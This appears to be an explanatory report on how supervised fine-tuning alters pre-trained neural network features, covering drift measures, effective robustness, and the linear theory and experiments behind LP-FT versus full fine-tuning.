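# How supervised fine-tuning changes pre-trained representations, and how partial fine-tuning measures what pre-training contributed

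## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the problem of attribution

Developers usually train a neural network in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a large, broad body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. When those examples include the right answers, such as X-rays labelled with a diagnosis, the second stage is called supervised fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as one of the usual ways to adapt a general base model to a particular domain.

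Pre-training is the expensive stage of training. For the largest models it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so people want to know what it contributes. The finished model's score is weak evidence of this, because fine-tuning can change much of what the model learned in pre-training, and a network can often learn a task well from the labelled examples alone. Anyone who wants to credit a pre-training method, or check a claim about one, has to separate the effect of pre-training from that of fine-tuning.

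### Layers, features, backbone and head

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer according to adjustable connection strengths, called weights, and passes on the results. These numbers, called activations, are the network's representation of the input; researchers also call them features. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and the features develop as a result, without anyone designing them. In an image network, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces.

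For what follows it helps to cut the network in two. The backbone is the pre-trained body, which computes the features. The head is the small output layer that developers add on top for a task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

f(x) = v · g(x)

where g(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes for an input x, and v is the head's list of weights. The head multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A new head normally starts from random weights, since pre-training had a different output to produce.

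Four kinds of pre-training recur in this literature:

- Supervised pre-training uses labels. The standard source is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the network learns to name the category.
- Contrastive pre-training pulls together the features of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes apart those of unrelated inputs. CLIP, an OpenAI model, does this with images and their captions.
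- Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. The language model BERT does so with words, and masked autoencoders do so with patches of an image.
- Next-token prediction trains the network to continue a sequence from what came before. Language models of the GPT family learn this way, a token being a word or a piece of one.

Supervised pre-training is the only kind here that depends on people to label the data. Researchers group the others under the name self-supervised learning.

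### From a frozen backbone to a fully trained one

When a pre-trained backbone gets a new head, training can update all, some or none of the backbone's weights. Linear probing freezes the whole backbone and trains only a linear head, so the score reflects how well a weighted sum of the pre-trained features predicts the answer. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Partial fine-tuning freezes some layers, usually the early ones, and trains the rest together with the head.

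Linear probing and full fine-tuning are two ends of the same scale. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied how many of a network's 24 blocks (small groups of layers) they tuned, from zero (linear probing) to all 24 (full fine-tuning).

What a score can measure depends on how much of the model is fine-tuned. With a frozen backbone, the score reflects the quality of the features learned in pre-training. Full fine-tuning may change those features considerably, so the score then reflects how good a starting point the pre-trained weights were. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) call these two properties representation quality and trainability in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, a study of models for brain recordings. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

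The baseline for full fine-tuning is training from scratch, which uses the same network and labelled data but starts from random weights. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the two methods minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting point, so any difference in results must come from there. This holds only if each run uses training settings that suit it. Jeon and colleagues give their randomly started networks a higher learning rate (larger steps in each weight update), because using the same rate for both would under-train these networks and exaggerate the benefit of pre-training.

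### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and effective robustness

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new test data from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different distribution, such as scans from another hospital, or sketches when the training set had photographs. The two can differ widely. Kumar and colleagues cite a network that was pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs. It reaches 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82% on STL, a different set of object photographs.

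Raw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because models that do better on ordinary test data tend to do better on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy even though it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

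Their remedy was to ask how much OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. Across a large collection of ImageNet models they found that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy closely on several shifts, and they used the fitted trend as the baseline. Effective robustness is the distance from it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The trend is a straight line when both accuracies are transformed with the logit function, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

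*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits such a line to ImageNet models' average accuracy over several shifts, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. Suppose a pre-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on the shifted sets part way through fine-tuning. The logit of 0.70 is 0.85. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.85, which converts back to an accuracy of 30%, so the model's effective robustness is 10 points. If further fine-tuning raises its scores to 80% and 42%, the line predicts 39%, and effective robustness falls to about 3 points although both accuracies went up. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) observed this pattern in real pre-trained models in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*.

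The final model in this example is not clearly worse, since a user comparing accuracies would prefer it. Effective robustness is a diagnostic quantity, and an intervention can raise it while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in OOD accuracy itself.

Effective robustness depends partly on which models are used to fit the trend line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits the line to fully fine-tuned models, so those models have roughly zero effective robustness on aggregate by construction. If pre-training had helped them all equally, the measure would show no benefit. Measuring what pre-training contributed requires a line fitted to models that were not pre-trained, so *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses models trained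 from scratch. From here on, effective robustness is measured relative to such models.

When models have different training data, their measured effective robustness also depends on the choice of in-distribution (ID) test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when a YFCC test set was used instead. A model looks more robust when the ID test set is unlike its training data, because its ID accuracy is then low and the line predicts low out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Shi and colleagues propose predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together, which means fitting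 a plane instead of a line.

### What a fine-tuned score mixes together

A model's score after fine-tuning has at least three sources: pre-training, the fine-tuning labels, and the architecture, which contributes something even with random weights.

The architecture's share can be large. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, froze seven published time series models and trained simple classifiers on their features, then did the same with untrained copies of each network. Over 183 pairings of model and dataset, the classifiers averaged 68.9% with pre-trained weights and 66.4% with random ones. Crediting the whole 68.9% to pre-training would therefore greatly overstate its contribution.

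The labels can hide differences as well as lead to false attributions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, fine-tuned 278 small networks whose pre-training differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order. Most learned the new task well in distribution, with a median accuracy of 0.89. On test cases that combined two groups of items that the fine-tuning data kept apart, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The pre-trained networks differed in an important way that in-distribution accuracy barely reflected.

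Separating the sources takes reference models. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, use four: the network at random weights, the pre-trained network, the network fine-tuned from it, and the network trained on the task from scratch. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, turn the comparison into a formula:

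transfer gain = s × (score with pre-training − score of the matched control)

The sign s is +1 for measures where higher is better and −1 for error measures. The control is a frozen random backbone with a trained head under probing, and the same network trained from scratch under full fine-tuning. In both cases, the control has the same architecture and training budget.

This subtraction does not divide the score into three separate shares, because what pre-training supplies overlaps with what the labels teach. With more labels, the network trained from scratch may catch up, and the gain then shrinks even though the pre-trained features haven't changed. A positive gain also doesn't prove that the network reused features. Neyshabur and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the task images until no learned visual feature could apply, and pre-trained weights still made training faster. They attributed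 this to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"Fine-tuning washes out pre-training" can mean any of four things, and authors sometimes slide from one to another within a paragraph.

| Claim | Models to compare | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The features moved | The pre-trained model and the fine-tuned one, on the same inputs | Their activations differ on a stated measure |
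| A useful property was lost | The same two models | The pre-trained model had the property; the fine-tuned model has less of it |
| Two pre-training methods became indistinguishable | Backbones from both methods, several pre-training runs of each, before and after fine-tuning | A clear difference before; afterwards, a difference smaller than a margin fixed in advance |
| Pre-training never helped | Pre-trained models and their matched controls | No gain on any task, shift or amount of labels that the claim covers |

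The weakest of the four claims is that the features moved, which is called representation drift. Accuracy scores cannot establish it, and it implies very little. If every feature is doubled and every weight in the head is halved, the drift is large but v · g(x) is unchanged for every input. Drift does harm when the head cannot compensate for it, as in feature distortion, where the features of some inputs change and those of others do not.

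To show that a model lost a property during fine-tuning, researchers have to specify the property and measure it beforehand. A pre-trained backbone has no head for the task, so the "before" figure usually comes from a linear probe or, for a model like CLIP that can classify from a written description, from the model without any task training. If the measured behaviour declines, the features behind it may be gone (erasure) or still present without showing in the output (suppression).

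This report uses "override" for cases where fine-tuning makes two pre-training methods indistinguishable. That is a claim about the methods, but most experiments test only one downloaded model per method. A result on a single model applies only to that model, even if the fine-tuning is repeated, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 separately pre-trained copies of BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also warn against reading their own non-significant differences as equivalence, since a small or noisy experiment will fail to separate almost anything. And if the methods scored alike before fine-tuning, there was no difference to override. Even a well-supported tie covers only the property measured. Methods that tie on in-distribution accuracy can still differ widely on out-of-distribution accuracy, as Yang and Park found with their networks.

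Two pre-training methods can tie with each other and both beat training from scratch by a wide margin, so override does not support the claim that pre-training never helped. That claim has to be tested against the controls, and the word "never" makes it very hard to defend. Pre-training that adds nothing to final accuracy may still speed up training, or help when labels are scarce or the data distribution shifts. The benefit can also depend on the kind of shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found pre-trained models that had almost no effective robustness on a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, but some of these models had a good deal of it on sketches.

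## Measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the features

Of the four claims in the table above, representation drift is the easiest to check. The investigator needs both models, a set of inputs and a way of comparing activations:

1. Choose inputs that were not part of the fine-tuning data, and keep the set fixed.
2. Run the pre-trained model on them and store the activations at each layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on the same inputs and store the activations at the same layers.
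4. Compare the two sets of activations layer by layer.

The choice of inputs can determine the result, because fine-tuning may move the features of some inputs much more than those of others (the next section covers the gap between ID and OOD inputs). Language models produce a vector for every token, so the investigator also has to choose which vectors to compare. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 texts per benchmark and, for some measures, averages the vectors of all tokens in a text. Averaging reduces storage, but it can hide a change that affects only a few tokens.

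### Five measures and their blind spots

Write h for the feature vector of one input at one layer before fine-tuning, and h′ for the vector after it. The most direct measure is the distance between them, relative to the original length:

relative Euclidean distance = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) averages this over 1,992 samples at each layer. Any movement counts, including harmless changes such as doubling every feature.

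Cosine distance depends only on direction:

cosine distance = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Small values are easy to underestimate. If a vector keeps its length, a cosine distance of 0.04 means it has turned by 16 degrees and its tip has moved by 28% of the vector's length.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of inputs. Stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix, X before fine-tuning and Y after, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

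CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars now stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, CKA takes each model's table of similarities between every pair of inputs and asks how well the two tables match. A value of 1 means a perfect match up to scale. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out, a pure rotation of the features leaves CKA near 1 however low the cosine similarity falls. CKA can also stay high while individual points move a long way, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), as long as their relative arrangement survives.

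Principal angles compare weights instead of activations, so they need no inputs. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they map to, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the strengths of these connections. Take the k strongest output directions before and after fine-tuning, U_k and U′_k. The angles θ₁ to θ_k between the two subspaces follow from

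cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of U_kᵀU′_k

*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) averages cos²θ over the 32 strongest directions, on both the input and the output side. The resulting overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It does not measure changes in the strengths, or in weaker directions outside the top 32. It also stays the same if two directions inside the subspace trade places, whereas comparing singular vectors one by one, as in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026), would give a cosine of 0 for both. Some training methods, including the one in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), are designed to limit these angles, and a later section covers them.

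The fifth measure is the change in probe accuracy:

probe change = accuracy of a probe on h′ − accuracy of a probe on h

Researchers can train separate linear probes on the frozen features of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, then score both probes on new examples. The scores measure only the property the probes were trained to predict. Training a new probe for the fine-tuned model also compensates for rotation and rescaling of the features, which would make the old probe inaccurate. Some studies skip the training and apply the model's own output layer to the intermediate features, a technique called the logit lens. A low score may then mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form the output layer can't decode yet.

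A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Four inputs have the features (10, 3, 1), (10, 3, −1), (10, −3, 1) and (10, −3, −1), and the property of interest is the sign of the third number. The table gives the average result for four possible changes.

| Change to the features | Relative Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | CKA | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers double | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
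| The first number rises by 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The three numbers change places in a cycle (a rotation) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The third number becomes 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 50% |

The rotation gives a cosine distance of 1, as if the old and new features were unrelated, but a CKA of 1, as if nothing had changed. Only the last change destroys the property, and it barely changes the first three measures, because the third number varies so little compared with the others that losing it hardly affects a distance or a similarity table.

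A further difficulty in real networks is that CKA does not identify individual features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features, or low CKA while encoding related ones.

### How fine-tuning separates labels in BERT

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, an early study of feature geometry, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned five BERT models, with 2 to 12 layers, on five language tasks. They grouped the feature vectors into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. The distance between two clusters measures how much room a classifier has to separate them.

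Fine-tuning made the arrangement of the features simpler. In the smallest model, the words in a part-of-speech task formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. Where each label already had a single cluster, fine-tuning still pushed the clusters apart, although a linear head could have separated them without changing the backbone. Much of the original layout remained. In the 12-layer model, the distances between labels before fine-tuning correlated with the distances afterwards at above 0.5, even in the higher layers.

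Fine-tuning on one task can move a set of label clusters apart, while fine-tuning on another can move the same clusters together. Zhou and Srikumar tested this on a task with 40 labels for the function of a preposition. A probe on the untuned 12-layer model reached 87.75%. Fine-tuning on the same task raised this to 89.58%, and fine-tuning on a related preposition task raised it to 88.53%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered it to 83.24%. Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so training on it drew all 40 clusters closer to their neighbours.

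Fine-tuning a 4-layer model on preposition function lowered its accuracy on that task from 86.26% to 85.08%. Zhou and Srikumar compared the layout of the labels in the training set with that in the test set, and found that fine-tuning reduced the correlation between the two from 0.82 to 0.44. The clusters had separated on the training examples in a way that the test examples did not follow. Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that this may explain the loss, but it is one case with a drop of about one point, and the same correlation also fell on tasks where accuracy rose.

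### Similar activations with different sparse features

In larger language models, cosine similarity often stays very high throughout fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined whether this means that little has changed. Chopra fully fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on four tasks. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training and 100 test examples each, but tool calling had only 50 training and 13 test examples.

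Chopra compared the activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, both directly and after passing them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. The autoencoders came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed. Each cell below gives the cosine similarity at the end of training, first for the raw activations and then for the sparse features, with a dictionary of about 262,000 entries.

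| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The gap is large in every task. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509 instead of 0.557, which doesn't affect the point.) One likely reason is that activation vectors share a large common component, like the 10 in the example above, which keeps the raw similarity high. Another is that a dictionary entry stays at exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off.

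The dictionary describes the original model and may fit the fine-tuned model less well, so 0.557 may reflect a worse fit as well as changed features. It therefore does not mean that almost half of the features changed. Interpreting its size would require knowing how far the sparse features move under a random change of the same magnitude.

Chopra also argues, on thinner evidence, that safety training acts unusually early in the network. Chopra looked for directions of change that switched unusually many dictionary entries, and labelled the ten most affected entries for each. For the refusal task, this gave 30 entries from three directions at layer 7 and 10 entries from one direction at layer 22. The similarity scores show the largest change at layer 22 for this task too.

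### Drift and forgotten facts

Drift is more informative when the same experiment also measures a loss of accuracy. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 10,000 invented facts that placed fictional locations in real countries. In one condition the locations' names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and in another they were random identifiers.

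Drift was measured on real places that the training data did not mention, as the cosine distance at layer 14 of 28 for the last token of each place name. It rose to about 0.05 in every condition during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 0.11 with realistic names. Accuracy on known facts also fell more with realistic names (10.3 points) than with random identifiers (2.1 points).

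Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the training on realistic names with self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalises the model when its output probabilities depart from those of the copy. Drift stayed near 5%, and the accuracy loss fell to roughly 3 points. When they instead penalised the distance between the models' weights, the accuracy loss remained near 10 points.

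They also checked whether the representations of the real places had all moved together. The cosine similarity between pairs of places changed by about 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.02 under self-distillation. So the representations had moved relative to one another, which a common rotation would not have caused.

This comparison is better evidence of harmful drift than an 11% figure alone, because the two naming conditions differ only in the names, and drift and forgetting rise together. It also shows that nearly half of the drift came with learning the question format and did little damage. It does not prove that the movement at layer 14 caused the forgetting, since both could result from changes elsewhere in the network.

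The study's main result, a loss of 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning and 2 under self-distillation, comes from a different experiment with 8,000 real facts the model knew and 8,000 it did not. In that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning ended at 78% accuracy on known facts outside the training set. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept this accuracy at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

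### Which layers move most

Most studies of language models find the largest drift near the output. Merchant and colleagues showed this for BERT in 2020, as *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recounts, and Zhou and Srikumar confirmed it. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets for sentiment, translation and question answering. For every combination of model and dataset, CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

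The same pattern seems to hold in larger models. Zhao and colleagues compared published base models with their fine-tuned versions. In the largest, OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average feature vector moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end.

Part of this pattern arises because the features at a late layer depend on the weights of all earlier layers. Small changes can build up with depth, and a late layer's features can drift even if its own weights stay fixed, so weight changes have to be measured separately. Zhao and colleagues measured them in OLMo2-13B and found updates of about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one, so in that model the late layers' own weights also changed more.

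How far the features drift depends heavily on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compared six language tasks under low-rank tuning, a method that restricts how many directions an update can use. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA remained high all the way to the final layer. On sentiment and grammatical acceptability, it fell in the upper layers as the restriction loosened.

Turkoglu and colleagues found a much larger contrast in image models. They measured the overlap between each model's strongest weight directions before and after fine-tuning. It averaged 0.99 for three models pre-trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on photograph tasks, but about 0.54 for models pre-trained on satellite data and fine-tuned on five satellite benchmarks. The target task accounts for part of this difference. DINOv2, one of the photograph models, kept an overlap of at least 0.96 on every photograph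 task, but only 0.61 on one satellite task and 0.12 on another.

Their satellite models also depart from the pattern of late layers changing most. The weight subspaces changed most in the early and middle layers and least near the output. This is a measure of weights, so it isn't directly comparable with the CKA results above, but the two measures can agree closely. Across five satellite models on one task, average subspace overlap and average CKA had a correlation of 0.92. It is therefore reasonable to expect the last layers of a language model to move most, but this needs checking for a new kind of data.

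### Why the size of the drift does not settle whether it did harm

Large drift can be harmless because the layers above can adapt to it. It can also be how the model learns the task, as when fine-tuning moves BERT's label clusters apart. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a crop-classification task. One lost most of its original weight structure, with weight overlap falling to about 0.1, and still reached 85.6% accuracy. The other kept an overlap of 0.7 to 0.8 and reached 87.9%.

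Drift can be small even when the loss is serious. The lost property may depend on features that vary little, as in the example of the four inputs. The damage may also be limited to a few inputs. If the features of one input in a hundred turn by 90 degrees and the rest don't change, the average cosine distance is 0.01. Or the investigator may have chosen inputs on which the damage doesn't show.

High similarity can also mean that the model has not adapted enough. In another of Turkoglu and colleagues' tests, a model pre-trained on radar images kept more of its original weight structure on an optical task than its counterpart pre-trained on optical images, but it scored 40.7, while the counterpart scored 63.6. Some drift also has little to do with the task, because noise in the training updates can slowly move features (discussed in a later section).

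How much a layer changes during fine-tuning is an unreliable guide to how much it matters. Li and colleagues estimated how much each connection in a network contributed to the task by approximating the effect of replacing its activations with ones from a corrupted input. The contributions were concentrated in a few layers, which often were not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that weights changed most in the upper layers, but that changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with improved performance.

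A more direct test is to undo the change in some layers and measure the effect. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored the original weights in four layers of a fine-tuned model at a time. Restoring layers 0 to 3 reduced the score to between 3 and 54, depending on the training data, while restoring any group of middle layers left it between 53 and 60. Zhao and colleagues exchanged a fifth of the layers at a time between OLMo2-13B and its fine-tuned version and found almost no effect. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.001 when they exchanged the first fifth and by 0.002 when they exchanged the last.

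The two results are hard to reconcile, and they come from different models and training data. Swapping layers is also an imperfect test, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during fine-tuning. A drop in the score may come from the mismatch between pre-trained and fine-tuned layers, even if fine-tuning changed nothing important in the restored layers.

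## Why full fine-tuning distorts good features

Feature drift does harm when one head can no longer work for every input. According to Kumar et al. (2022), full fine-tuning tends to cause this because it changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data, while the head, which all inputs share, adjusts to the changed features. Inputs that lie in other directions keep their old features but go through a head adjusted to the new ones.

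### The linear model

The theory uses a network in which both parts are linear. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and the output is

f(x) = vᵀBx

The correct answers come from an ideal head v⋆ and an ideal backbone B⋆, whose product w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ gives the true weight of each input number. Pre-training supplies a backbone B₀ close to B⋆. The training inputs cover only some of the d possible directions (Kumar and colleagues suggest 5,000 out of 10,000, with 100 features). Many combinations of v and B therefore fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

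Take one training example with input x and target y, and write e = vᵀBx − y for the error. With a squared loss, the gradients are

gradient for B = 2e · vxᵀ

gradient for v = 2e · Bx

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0. A training step changes Bu by a multiple of v(xᵀu), so the features in direction u keep their pre-trained values however long training lasts. Features along the training inputs keep changing until the error reaches zero.

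The head and backbone also move together, because each gradient contains the other part. If the steps are very small, the two changes match in such a way that

vvᵀ − BBᵀ

keeps its starting value throughout training. A head that has to travel a long way from its random start therefore drags the backbone with it. Later theory still relies on this conserved balance. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), for example, applies it to diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own pair of weights, one per layer.

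### A worked example

A small example with two input numbers and one feature shows the process. The true weights are w⋆ = (1, 1), so the right answer is the sum of the two numbers. The pre-trained feature B = (0.707, 0.707) has the same direction as w⋆, so it only needs scaling. The single training input is (1, 0), with target 1.

Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414 and the predictor vB = (1, 1). The predictor's second weight is correct even though the second input coordinate was zero in the training data.

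Full fine-tuning, with a head that starts at 0, goes differently:

1. The second entry of B cannot move, because the training input is zero there. It stays at 0.707.
2. The balance B₁² − v² starts at 0.5 and keeps that value.
3. Training stops when the prediction is correct, which means vB₁ = 1.
4. Together these two equations give v ≈ 0.884 and B₁ ≈ 1.132.
5. The predictor is therefore (1, 0.884 × 0.707), or about (1, 0.625).

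The fully fine-tuned model fits the training example as well as the probe does, but it is wrong by 0.375 on the input (0, 1). The first entry of B grew during training, so a head of 0.884 was enough to fit the training example. The second entry did not grow, so the model would have needed a head of 1.414 to get (0, 1) right.

If fine-tuning starts from the probed head instead, the error e is already zero, so both gradients are zero and the predictor stays at (1, 1). If the head starts at 1, partway to its probed value, fine-tuning ends with a predictor of about (1, 0.80).

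### A lower bound on the OOD error

Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens in general in the linear model. If L is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, then at every moment of fine-tuning

√L ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

In words, the OOD error cannot fall below a certain level, and that level is higher when the head starts further from the ideal one. The quantities are:

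- **Σ** describes how the OOD inputs spread over the possible directions. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), is their average squared extent in the direction where they have least.
- **θ_max** is the largest principal angle between the input directions that B₀ uses and the directions missing from the training data. The cosine is zero if B₀ uses some direction that lies entirely within the training data.
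- **k** is the number of features.
- **φ** is the error of the starting head v₀, defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. It is zero for the ideal head and usually large for a random one.
- **‖w⋆‖** is the length of the vector of true weights.
- **ε** is the distance between B₀ and B⋆, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

In the worked example, φ is 2, ‖w⋆‖ is 1.414, the cosine is 0.707 and ε is 0. If the OOD inputs spread equally in both directions, with σ_min(Σ) = 1, the lower bound on the error is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.375. The theorem therefore guarantees that some error remains, but it doesn't estimate that error closely.

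The proof shows that at any given time the network is wrong on either the training inputs or inputs in the unseen directions, so stopping early does not help. Features in the unseen directions never change, so the network can be right there only if the head comes close to v⋆. But the conserved balance means that moving the head that far also changes the features along the training inputs, which makes the output wrong for them.

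A larger ε lowers the bound because a flaw in the pre-trained features can cancel the distortion. Suppose the pre-trained feature in the example were (0.6, 0.8), which puts too much weight on the second number. Probing would then give (1, 1.33), and full fine-tuning would give (1, 0.73), which is slightly closer to the truth. With the opposite flaw, (0.8, 0.6), probing would give (1, 0.75) and full fine-tuning would give (1, 0.51), which is further from the truth. Kumar and colleagues consider such cancellation very unlikely, but their proof does not rule it out.

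On in-distribution (ID) data, full fine-tuning has an advantage over training only a head. If the pre-trained features are imperfect and the training data is varied enough, no head on top of the frozen features can fit the data exactly. Full fine-tuning can correct the features so that a head fits exactly.

### Results on ten distribution shifts

The linear theory suggests that finding a good head before training the backbone would reduce the distortion. LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) trains a linear head on the frozen backbone, then trains the whole network starting from that head. Developers already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to study it as a way to improve OOD accuracy.

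The experiments compared the three methods on six training sets and ten OOD test sets. One network was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Another was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The backbones, including CLIP, were pre-trained with contrastive learning.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
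|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets, but three of those sets, all tested with CLIP models, account for much of the average 7-point gap. Probing led by 24 points on the sketch task and by 18 on both ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers). In its other five wins, it led by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

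LP-FT also has the best ID accuracy, which might by itself explain some of its OOD accuracy. To check this, Kumar and colleagues compared training checkpoints with the same 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On STL, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%, so LP-FT has higher effective robustness here.

To test the prediction about early stopping, they used OOD accuracy, which a developer would not normally have, to choose the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning. They chose the settings for probing in the same way. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. The order reversed on the satellite images, where fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%.

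The evidence on the features themselves is less clear. Living-17 is a set of animal photographs whose OOD images show different kinds of the same animals, such as polar bears instead of black bears. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between an image's features before and after training.

| Method | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
| LP-FT | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

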